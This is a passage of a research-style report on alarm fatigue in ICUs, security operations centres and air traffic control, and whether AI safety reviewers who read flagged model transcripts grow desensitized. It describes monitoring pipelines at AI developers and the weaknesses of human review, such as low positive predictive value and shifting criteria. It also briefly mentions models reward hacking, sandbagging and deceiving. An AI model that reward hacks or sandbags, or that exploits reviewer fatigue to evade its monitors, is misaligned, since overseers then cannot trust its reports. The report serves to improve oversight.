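# Alarm fatigue in hospitals and security operations, and whether AI safety staff become desensitized in the same way

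## What alarm fatigue is and three explanations for it

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms in people who have been receiving a lot of them. The term comes from hospitals, where bedside machines sound so often that nurses sometimes come late or don't come at all. Computer security teams usually call the same problem alert fatigue. AI companies now employ people whose work looks similar. They read records of what AI models did, most of it harmless, and decide what needs a second look. The term "alarm fatigue" is used for several different things, which need to be separated before asking whether these reviewers also become less responsive.

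A monitor beside an intensive-care bed measures heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and each measurement has an upper and a lower limit. If a value stays outside its limits for a few seconds, the monitor sounds a tone or shows a message, according to *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, an observational study of intensive-care patients. The nurse then has to work out which bed and which machine the sound comes from, judge how urgent it is, and go and look. Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 nurses from a 42-bed unit in Taiwan for *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*. The nurses described running to a red alarm no matter whose patient it was. They also partly controlled how many alarms there were, because they would often widen the limits for a stable patient so that ordinary fluctuations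 didn't set off the monitor.

The analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and investigates alerts. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a 14-month study by Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), two doctoral students took jobs as analysts in a large university's SOC. An alert there might show that a computer on campus had contacted a suspicious outside address. The analyst looks the address up in databases of known threats, searches the logs for the machine that contacted it, traces the machine to its owner, and either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to someone with the authority to investigate further or stop the activity. Much of a shift is spent copying values from one browser tab to the next, and only a small fraction on deciding whether the intrusion is real. Security people call this first pass tier 1,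 and more senior analysts see only the alerts it escalates. Tier 1 handles most alerts, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

A nurse who doubts an alarm can often check it by looking at the patient, but a security analyst has to do several lookups for every doubtful alert.

### False, non-actionable and actionable alarms

A false alarm reports a condition that is absent. For example, a sensor slips off a finger and the monitor reports a false drop in blood oxygen. A non-actionable alarm is correct but requires no action. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a real but brief drop in blood oxygen. An actionable alarm is correct and requires someone to act. In a SOC, the distinction between false and non-actionable alarms is less clear. A routine software update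 that triggers a detection rule is a false alarm if the rule is meant to find malware, but a non-actionable one if the rule only reports unusual traffic.

Statistics about alarms often don't make this distinction. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*, a study of intensive-care nurses, repeats an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarms are "false or clinically insignificant". This figure doesn't show how much a better sensor would help, because a better sensor wouldn't prevent correct alarms that need no action. Preventing those requires changing the alarm limits.

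Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true:

PPV = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

It depends on how rare the event is as well as on how good the detector is. If *p* is the share of cases that are serious, *h* the share of serious cases that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, then

PPV = *hp* ÷ [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

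Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 transcripts, each recording what a user or program asked of a model, what the model wrote and what it did. Ten of them contain a serious problem. The company runs a monitor, an automatic system (usually another AI model) that reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 serious transcripts (90%) and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990 (0.1%). Someone then has about 1,009 flagged transcripts to read, of which only 9 are serious. That is a PPV of 0.9%, even though the monitor catches most serious transcripts and rarely flags others.

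Catching all ten serious transcripts would barely raise the PPV, since 10 true flags in 1,010 is still only 1%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags tenfold would raise it to 9 in 109, or about 8%. If serious transcripts were a hundred times as common, almost half of the original monitor's flags would be correct.

Security researchers call this problem the base-rate fallacy, following work by Axelsson. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) still list it among the main causes of alert fatigue, and cite one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Base rates at AI developers can be lower still. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for security incidents. A first automatic scan passed 9.2 million of them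 to a second scan, which found the four incidents the company already knew about.

PPV doesn't measure whether a true alarm was worth raising. A ward could have a PPV of 90% even if hardly any of its alarms needed a nurse.

### Overload, discounting and desensitization

Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications to settle on a definition and found that many described alarm fatigue loosely or not at all. In their working definition, alarms lead to sensory overload, emotional strain, and "a gradual desensitization or reduced responsiveness". The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses also defines alarm fatigue as an overload that results in desensitization. Definitions like these build the cause into the term, which makes it impossible to ask which cause is at work. It is safer to use "alarm fatigue" only for the drop in response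 and to treat the possible causes as competing hypotheses.

Overload is a failure to respond because a person has more alarms or other tasks than they have time or attention for. For example, two alarms sound at once and the nurse answers only one. If overload is the cause, responses should get worse on busy shifts and recover on quiet ones, and even a credible alarm may go unanswered on a busy shift. Intensive-care nurses interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described this kind of overload, which came and went with patients' conditions, staffing and the nurse's own state. The remedy is fewer alarms or more staff.

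Shanmugham and colleagues looked for this in a simulator, where 30 nurses and nursing assistants cared for three mannequins. Half worked with a monitor on its default settings, which produced 18 alarms, and half with settings adapted to the patient, which produced 11. The second group reported a lower workload and addressed 87% of their alarms, against 69% in the default group. The response rates could have differed this much without any change in behaviour, because the seven alarms removed all needed no action. Both versions had the same eight actionable alarms, so participants who always answered those and about half of the others would have produced roughly these percentages. The lower share of addressed alarms that were mishandled, 2.6% against 9.5%, is better evidence that the number of alarms itself affected performance.

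Discounting is responding less to a kind of alarm because past alarms of that kind were mostly false or needed no action. Michels and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect, in which false alarms wear down trust until staff disregard a real one. The learned expectation may be accurate. A reviewer who assumes that each of the 1,009 flags above is probably nothing will be right 99% of the time. If discounting is the cause, staff should respond least to the kinds of alarm that have been least reliable, so a nurse would ignore the oxygen sensor that keeps slipping but still run to a red alarm. Staff would still discount unreliable alarms after a quiet shift. They would respond again if the alarms became more reliable, though perhaps slowly, since a person who has stopped checking gets few chances to notice the improvement.

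Desensitization is a lasting fall in how serious or upsetting an event seems after repeated exposure, even when the person knows the event is real, so credible alarms don't prevent it. It should also persist after the workload drops and the detector improves, which makes it the most worrying of the three explanations and the hardest to show. Counting answered alarms isn't enough to show it, so researchers have to tell people that a case is genuine and ask how bad they think it is.

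Exposure to real harm can also make staff more alert to alarms. One nurse whom Lu and colleagues interviewed remembered a patient who pulled out his own breathing tube, bled heavily and died. The nurse said "Everyone seems insensitive to alarms", but described being tense and on alert at every alarm since the death.

Few studies have tried to tell the explanations apart. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received about 1.6 million on-screen alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. They reasoned that an overloaded clinician would accept fewer alerts as the work grew heavier, the patients more complicated or the alerts more repetitive, while a desensitized clinician would respond well to a new alert at first and then less and less.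 Overload would call for reducing the workload and the number of uninformative alerts, and desensitization for retiring old alerts and making the remaining ones look new.

Each additional reminder per visit about recommended care, such as vaccinations, was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats (the same reminder for the same patient in the same year) was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients and visits made no difference. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

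Ancker and colleagues interpret this as support for overload and evidence against desensitization, but they divide the explanations slightly differently from this report. They counted repeated alerts towards overload, yet repeats are the alerts that clinicians have most reason to think uninformative, and ignoring them for that reason would be discounting. They raise that possibility themselves as probability matching, the tendency to act on a signal about as often as doing so has proved useful. By desensitization they meant a declining response. They didn't measure how serious the clinicians thought anything was, and a doctor can dismiss a reminder about diabetes tests while taking diabetes as seriously as ever. Their results are some evidence, from six reminders, that responses to alerts don't automatically decline over time. They cite an exception, a trial by Embi and Leonard in which response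 to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

Another possible explanation is that staff notice the alarm, believe it and think it serious, but do nothing because no rule tells them what to do or they lack the authority to act. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, another interview study, described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and dismissing a prompt to update the resuscitation status, which wasn't a priority at the time. Other participants complained of alerts that didn't fit their role. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, evidently thinks rules matter, since its safety goal on alarms calls for hospital policies on how staff set, change and disable them. If missing rules or authority are the problem, staff will say when asked that they noticed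 the alarm and thought it serious. Their response will improve once someone writes a rule or puts a person in charge, even if the number of alarms stays the same.

A single missed alarm rarely shows which explanation is right. A nurse in Taiwan told Lu and colleagues about a ventilator alarm that sounded while she was bathing a patient. The coworker responsible for the ventilated patient was busy with paperwork and did nothing, and later said she had assumed the alarm wasn't from her patient. Overload fits because she was busy with paperwork. Discounting fits if most alarms she could hear had turned out to be someone else's. A missing rule about who checks when nobody is sure whose alarm it is also fits.

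### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in experimental psychology, separates two reasons why a person might miss serious cases. One is that the person can't tell them from harmless ones. The other is that the person can, but wants more evidence before calling anything serious. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures the ability to tell cases apart, and the criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person demands:

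d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of serious cases that the person calls serious, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the person calls serious. Both rates measure the person's judgments, not the machine's. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28.

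A reviewer who escalates 90% of serious transcripts and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. Suppose that a year later the same reviewer escalates only 78% of the serious ones. If the reviewer now escalates 3.7% of harmless transcripts, d′ is still 2.56 and c has risen to about 0.5, which means the reviewer tells serious from harmless as well as before but is less willing to escalate. If the reviewer instead escalates 22% of harmless transcripts, c is still 0 and d′ has dropped to about 1.5, which means the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart. A manager who counts only missed serious transcripts would see no difference between these two changes.

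Overload should mostly lower d′, since a hurried reader discriminates less well, and it should also leave some cases undecided. Ndichu and colleagues propose counting those separately, as an "uninvestigated rate". Discounting should raise c for the kinds of flag with a poor record. Desensitization should raise c too, so researchers would have to look at cases whose credibility is beyond doubt to distinguish the two. If staff lacked only a rule or the authority to act, their private ratings of cases would show no change in d′ or c even as escalations dwindled.

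A high criterion is a fault only when the reviewer asks for more evidence than the stakes justify. When one flag in a hundred is true and every escalation takes up a colleague's afternoon, a sensible reviewer asks for more evidence than when half the flags are true.

### Red-teamers, evaluators and incident reviewers

Three jobs at AI developers and testing bodies involve looking at worrying model behaviour day after day.

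A red-teamer tries to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its faults. Red-teamers invent requests and situations that might draw out bad behaviour, read what the model does, and try again with a variation. For example, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff tried before release to get the model to reveal hidden goals, reason deceptively, undermine safeguards and conceal dangerous abilities.

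An evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do and interprets the results, which involves a lot of reading. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting hacking exercises, many longer than 10,000 words. Staff first read a sample of failures by hand, then searched the whole set automatically for what they had noticed. One model had refused to take part in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score was a poor measure of its skill. Evaluators also look for misconduct. METR, an independent evaluation group, had people review 2,690 runs by hand for its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 runs. The reviewers were mainly looking for reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, where it underperforms on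 purpose. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that reading everything by hand can take far too long and that spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating. It recommends using AI tools for most of the reading.

An incident reviewer examines activity that a monitor has flagged and decides whether to act on it. This job is the closest to the tier 1 analyst's. *How we monitor internal coding agents* (March 2026) describes the process at OpenAI, where an AI monitor reads nearly all the work that AI coding agents do inside the company, and the more severe cases go to a person within 30 minutes. Anthropic's risk report describes a longer process for Mythos Preview. One model flags transcripts, a second stage filters out common kinds of false positive and summarises the rest, and researchers read around 50 a week and escalate those they think need it.

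Unlike a nurse, who hopes that an alarm is false, a red-teamer is trying to elicit bad output. Red-teamers therefore see few false alarms that could teach them to discount later ones. But they repeatedly see real misbehaviour in a setting where nobody gets hurt, which could plausibly desensitize them. Their work also creates alerts that other staff must review. According to IT Brief UK, many of the moderate-severity alerts that OpenAI's monitor raised in its first five months came from the company's own red-teaming, and staff in its safety and security teams had to review them. Such alerts are correct but need no action, so a long run of them gives reviewers a reason to discount the next one.

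## Laboratory experiments on false alarms, rare targets and repeated wrongdoing

Experimenters in a laboratory can decide which alarms are true and see how people's responses change, whereas staff in a hospital or an AI company don't know in advance which alarms will turn out to be true. Four groups of experiments are relevant to alarm fatigue, covering false warnings, rare targets, categories whose members become rarer or more common, and misdeeds that people read about more than once. Most participants were students or people recruited online, so the results may not all hold for trained staff.

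### False alarms

Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) gave the effect its name in psychology. When Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off and threatened them again, the second threat frightened them less. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note for disaster agencies that cites the book, applies the idea to public warnings. According to the note, warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to take precautions, and agencies can reduce the resulting scepticism by being open.

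If people are less afraid here, it could mean that they no longer believe the shock is coming, which is discounting, or that they still expect it but mind it less, which is desensitization. The advice about openness only makes sense if the problem is discounting, because honestly explaining why the last flood warning was wrong can restore trust in the next one but doesn't make a flood seem any worse.

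Later experiments varied how many alarms were true and measured how people responded. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) started from the base-rate problem, which is that even a very sensitive detector can have a low positive predictive value (PPV, the share of its warnings that are true) when the danger is rare. Participants responded more slowly when the PPV was lower.

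Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied whether people responded to alarms at all. Alarms went off while 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding hand-eye coordination task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and had three levels of urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an urgent one. Most students showed probability matching, meaning they answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true.

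Probability matching is a poor strategy for being right as often as possible. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and a student answers 75% of them, without being able to tell which are which. The student will be right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time, whereas someone who answers every alarm will be right 75% of the time. If only 25% are true, matching again gives 62.5% and ignoring every alarm gives 75%. Ignoring every alarm would be dangerous in a cockpit, where missing a fire is far worse than checking a false alarm. But that reasoning doesn't explain why students matched, since it would have led them to answer nearly every alarm.

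This is good evidence for discounting. The main task was demanding however reliable the alarms were, so lack of time alone can't explain why students answered the unreliable alarms less often. Desensitization can't easily explain it either, because students who heard fewer true alarms had less exposure to real trouble.

Ignoring unreliable alarms can also have benefits. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), gave student pilots an imperfect system that warned of other aircraft. As the system became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less but did better on their other task. Wickens and Colcombe still considered missed conflicts worse than false alarms. A setting with four false alarms for every miss improved the pilots' accuracy and their performance on the other task.

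#### A field test with air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is a good place to look for the same effect among professionals. The controllers' computers raise a conflict alert when two aircraft seem to be heading too close to each other. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at American centres handling aircraft between airports were nuisance alerts, meaning that they needed no response. They based the estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it can't show whether controllers respond when they should. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, wrote that the cry-wolf effect was already a suspected factor in some collisions.

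In a companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the same group examined radar recordings from around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the rules allow. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts responded to true ones no less often and no later than controllers elsewhere, and their aircraft came too close no more often. This suggests that false alerts had not led them to discount true ones.

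The recordings suggest a reason. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the aircraft on their screens. An alert that only confirms what a person has seen can be wrong half the time without doing much harm. The students in the laboratory had a separate task, so they had to rely much more on the alarm. Most analysts and incident reviewers are more like the students, since they don't look at a log or transcript until something flags it.

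The controllers' result comes from only five facilities, which may be too few to detect a modest trend, and the facilities differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. The controllers' alerts were also right about half the time, making them far more credible than the flags in the earlier example of a monitor with a PPV of 0.9%. Wickens and colleagues' data are therefore evidence against the idea that false alarms always weaken professionals' responses, but they don't show what happens when nearly every alarm is false.

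### Rare targets

People also miss things when they search without an alarm. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of pictures did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of cases that contain a target. Other researchers have since found it in searches for road hazards, weapons in luggage and cancers in breast scans.

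Later work mostly suggests that people miss rare targets because they adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they want more evidence before reporting a target, rather than because they get worse at seeing them. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had observers look for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays. Lowering the prevalence of targets from 50% to 2% greatly increased misses, and a stricter criterion accounted for most of the increase.

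The evidence for this comes from the other kind of error. Suppose the volunteers in the 2005 experiment had wrongly reported a target in 7% of the empty pictures when targets were common. (This figure is invented, to make the arithmetic simple.) Several different changes could then raise their misses to 30%, and they have different effects on false reports:

| What changes when targets become rare | Misses | False reports | d′ |
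|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (targets still common) | 7% | 7% | 3.0 |
| The person wants more evidence | 30% | 0.8% | 3.0 |
| The person gets worse at telling targets from other objects | 30% | 7% | 2.0 |
| The person answers "nothing there" without looking in a quarter of cases | 30% | 5% | 2.1 |

In actual searches, false reports usually fall as targets become rare, which fits a stricter criterion for reporting one. This shift in criterion accounts for the effect "largely, but not entirely", according to *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a study of decisions about images of skin lesions. People searching for rare targets also tend to give up sooner when they haven't found anything, and they will miss a target they never look at, however strict or lax their criterion is.

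Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) disagree about the main cause, attributing most misses to inattention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and tracked how often the participants' minds wandered. Their explanation is hard to rule out from error rates alone because, as the last row of the table shows, a person who drifts off in a quarter of cases also makes fewer false reports, and so seems to have a somewhat stricter criterion as well as a lower d′.

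Signal detection theory also gives a formula for how strict the criterion should be. Someone who just wants as many right answers as possible should set it at

c = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ d′

where *p* is the prevalence. With a d′ of 3.0 and targets in half the pictures, c should be 0. With targets in 1% of them it should be about 1.5, and the person would then miss about half of all targets. So in the table's example, the volunteers who missed 30% had moved their criterion less than this rule recommends. The rule treats every error as equally bad, though. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false report, the optimal criterion at 1% prevalence goes back to 0. Whether screeners who miss 30% of rare weapons are making a mistake therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a weapon than to open a harmless bag.

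Of the three explanations for alarm fatigue, discounting fits the low-prevalence effect best, because people who expect few targets require more evidence before reporting one. It is not an exact match, since no alarm has lost its credibility. Mind wandering also differs from overload, because a bored searcher has plenty of time, and giving that person fewer cases might not help.

### Categories that widen and narrow

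Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found what looks like the opposite. In their first study, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, for half a second each and said whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters gradually made blue dots rarer for some of the students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had called purple at the start. Students who saw a steady mix judged the dots the same way throughout.

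The effect persisted when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become rarer, when they made the change suddenly, and when they told students to be consistent and paid some of them for it. It also appeared with other materials. In one study, participants judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, and once threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral ones as threatening. In another, participants played members of an ethics board and decided on 240 proposals for scientific studies. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

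Levari and colleagues concluded that people who reduce a problem may fail to notice their success. Red-teamers and many evaluators are in the opposite situation, because bad behaviour is common in what they read. In one of the seven studies, the experimenters made blue dots more common, and students became less likely to call a given dot blue. If the same happened with misconduct, an evaluator who moved from ordinary transcripts to a collection full of cheating would gradually stop counting the milder cases as cheating. But Levari and colleagues ran this version only with dots, not with threatening faces or unethical proposals.

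The result with common dots resembles desensitization in that more exposure makes the same item seem a weaker example of its kind, but it lacks the "lasting" part of the definition. Levari and colleagues attribute the change to people judging each item against the others they have recently seen. If so, a person's standard should recover when the mix changes back, and a few days of reading ordinary transcripts might be enough. Also, someone who stops calling a dot blue may only have changed how they use the word, not how they see the dot.

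#### Why rarity makes people stricter in some experiments and laxer in others

Observers in the X-ray experiment were less willing to report a weapon when weapons were rare, whereas Levari's students became more willing to call a dot blue when blue dots were rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to feedback. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Everyone judged 600 dots with the computer telling them after each one whether they were right, and 600 without this feedback. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots.

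When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. In both cases, their ability to tell the colors apart (d′) hardly changed, but the amount of evidence they needed to call a dot blue (their criterion) did. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave similar results.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people notice mainly that they are saying "no" a lot, so they compensate by saying "yes" more. Feedback lets them notice their mistakes, and when hardly any dots are blue, most mistakes are purple dots called blue, so people try to correct this by saying "blue" less.

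The order of the two conditions also mattered. People who had the feedback condition first kept their strict criterion for at least a few hundred judgments after the feedback stopped, and in the experiment with shapes they showed no widening at all.

This matters for anyone who reviews flagged cases, because their feedback is usually one-sided. An analyst who escalates a harmless alert hears about it from the colleague whose time it wasted, but one who closes a real attack as harmless may not find out for months, if ever. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this kind of feedback, but by their reasoning it should push people towards a strict criterion even more than full feedback does, since every mistake they hear about is an unnecessary escalation. Reviewers who never learn how any of their cases turned out should instead drift towards flagging too much as serious cases become rarer, so long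 exposure to harmless cases may not always make people less responsive.

### Repeated wrongdoing

The experiments on alarms, searches and dots mostly measured whether people responded to something or recognised it. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 people rated how unethical various acts were, which comes closer to measuring desensitization. The acts included misconduct by businesses and everyday wrongs, and participants had read about some of them earlier in the experiment. They judged those acts less unethical and less deserving of punishment than acts that were new to them. In the two experiments that used headlines about companies, the difference was about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

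In these experiments, participants gave their ratings only minutes after the first reading. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, therefore ran a longer experiment during people's daily lives. For 15 days they texted American adults five news headlines a day and paid them to reply with how interesting they found each one. Eight of the headlines described invented corporate misdeeds, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and participants received each of these between one and 15 times. On day 16, the 607 people who finished rated those eight misdeeds and eight new ones.

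On average, they rated the repeated misdeeds 79.40 out of 100 for unethicality and the new ones 80.85. The standardised effect (dz), which is the average difference divided by how much the difference varies from person to person, was 0.12. If the differences follow a normal curve, about 55% of people rated the repeated misdeeds more leniently than the new ones and 45% more harshly. The laboratory effect had been about twice as large (dz = 0.25).

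Each additional viewing lowered ratings by less than the one before. Ratings fell by 0.80 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of times a person had seen the headline, counting the final survey. Someone who saw a headline 16 times would rate the misdeed about 2.2 points lower than someone who saw it once. If the same curve continued well beyond the tested range, a thousand viewings would lower the rating by about 5.5 points.

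The same participants also rated the repeated headlines as more likely to be true, at 51 out of 100 against 47 for new ones. Discounting is therefore an unlikely explanation for their weaker condemnation of the acts, since people who discount a report find it less credible. Overload is also unlikely, because participants received only five text messages a day. The remaining explanation is desensitization, and the effect was still present a day or more after people had last read the headline.

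#### Weakened emotion

Effron's explanation is that people get less angry each time they read about a misdeed, and that they judge how wrong it is partly by how angry it makes them. In Pillai and colleagues' data, lower anger statistically accounted for about 1 point of the 1.4-point difference, and the misdeeds seeming less unusual accounted for about a quarter of a point. Pillai and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis can't prove that anger caused the change in judgment. Effron has stronger evidence from an experiment in which the effect disappeared when people were told to base their moral judgments on reason and not on emotion.

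Reviewers at AI companies who grade cases against written criteria do something close to what those instructions asked for. They might become less upset by deceptive model behaviour without rating it less serious. Desensitization would be more likely to affect which findings a red-teamer reports if they decide by gut feeling.

#### Replications and limits

Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, studied how people judge a misdeed when they hear about it from several sources. They reasoned that repetition should dull people's anger but also lead them to think many others are paying attention, which should make the misdeed seem worse. They ran five experiments with 3,939 people. Hearing about a misdeed from three news outlets or three individuals usually still made people more lenient. In one experiment, they also showed people that a misdeed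 had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still weakened people's emotions, but it no longer reduced their condemnation.

The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* describes two of the replications. In one, 1,003 British participants read differently worded headlines about the same misdeeds, attributed to different outlets, and rated the familiar misdeeds 1.9 points lower than new ones (a dz of 0.11). In the other, 807 participants saw the same headline shared by different social-media users and rated the familiar misdeeds 3.1 points lower (a dz of 0.15). Some of these participants had to imagine that their friends would see their ratings on social media, but this didn't weaken the effect as Brady and Effron had expected.

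The moral repetition effect therefore seems real but small, though Effron took part in all of these studies. People who had seen a misdeed many times still rated it about 79 out of 100. A drop of one or two points would matter only for cases already close to the line between reporting and ignoring.

These experiments also differ from a red-teamer's work. The participants read repeatedly about the same misdeed, sometimes in different words, while a red-teamer sees hundreds of different deceptions by different models. Anger may plausibly fade in the same way for a whole kind of misconduct, but the experiments with headlines don't test that. And the participants didn't have to do anything about what they read. Someone who thinks a misdeed is slightly less terrible may be just as quick to report it if reporting is their job.

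### From volunteers to professionals

Training and experience don't reliably protect people. Radiologists and American airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), and the effect is hard to reduce. Air traffic controllers, however, showed no sign of a cry-wolf effect, so it isn't safe to assume that professionals behave like undergraduates.

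Real targets are often much rarer than an experiment can make them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks. In the security operations centre mentioned earlier, about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a participant would have to judge 100,000 cases to see ten real ones, too few to measure a miss rate with any precision. Misses rise as prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, but nobody knows whether they keep rising at the same pace down to 0.01%.

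The incentives are different too. Lyu and colleagues paid their first group $6 an hour, and calling a purple dot blue harmed nobody. A nurse or an analyst may face an inquiry after a miss, which should lower the criterion, but every false escalation takes time and loses goodwill, which should raise it. An experiment without these consequences can show that people's criteria move, but not where a professional's criterion will settle.

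Professionals can also consult definitions, examples and colleagues, which may keep their standards steady, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Levari's students' standards drifted even when they were paid to be consistent, and showing people examples of the category made no difference to the shift in Lyu and colleagues' control experiments.

The biggest gap in these experiments is their short duration. Levari's students judged 1,000 dots, and even Pillai and colleagues' participants took part for just over two weeks. Neither experiment would show a fall in concern that builds up over three years in a job, or one that goes away after a month. Comparing experienced staff with newcomers wouldn't settle whether concern falls over time, because people upset by the work may leave. Those who stay would then be calmer than the newcomers even if nobody had changed.

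## Video and log studies of how clinicians respond to alarms

Hospital monitors log their alarms, and electronic patient records log the alerts that appear on doctors' screens. Researchers have used these logs, sometimes with video, to measure how trained staff respond during weeks or years of ordinary work.

### How many alarms there are and how many matter

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) is based on a log of every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in five intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days, nearly one a second across the units' 77 beds. Most were silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes, so a nurse with two patients would have heard one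 about every four minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds that the team considered important enough to be audible. They compared each alarm with seven electrical traces of the heart and any readings of blood pressure and oxygen. They counted an alarm for a stopped heart as false if the pressure in the patient's artery hadn't dropped. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Many of the true ones needed no action either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

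The 88.8% figure comes from about one in 200 of the month's alarms, and other kinds of alarm have different problems. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) classified 2,445 alarms about patients' condition at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. On a general ward, only 24% of the blood oxygen alarms were correct. The ward's heart-rate alarms were correct 87% of the time, yet none of the 266 required action. A better sensor could therefore prevent most of the oxygen alarms but few of the heart-rate ones. Overall, 1% of the ward's alarms were actionable, compared with 13% in intensive care, where the children had heart or lung failure.

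### Two video studies at one children's hospital

Bonafide's group studied whether nurses respond more slowly after a run of non-actionable alarms. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half of them in intensive care and half on the ward, with up to six small cameras in each room. The recordings covered 210 hours and 5,070 alarms. One child set off 1,430 alarms in five hours, nearly all while a nurse was at the bedside, and the researchers excluded that child from the analysis.

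The researchers measured the time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door. They included only alarms that could signal a threat to life and that sounded while no clinician was in the room. For each of 647 such alarms, they counted the non-actionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous 120 minutes. The table shows the time within which nurses had responded to half and to three quarters of the alarms.

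| Non-actionable alarms in the previous 120 minutes | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: three quarters | Ward: half | Ward: three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
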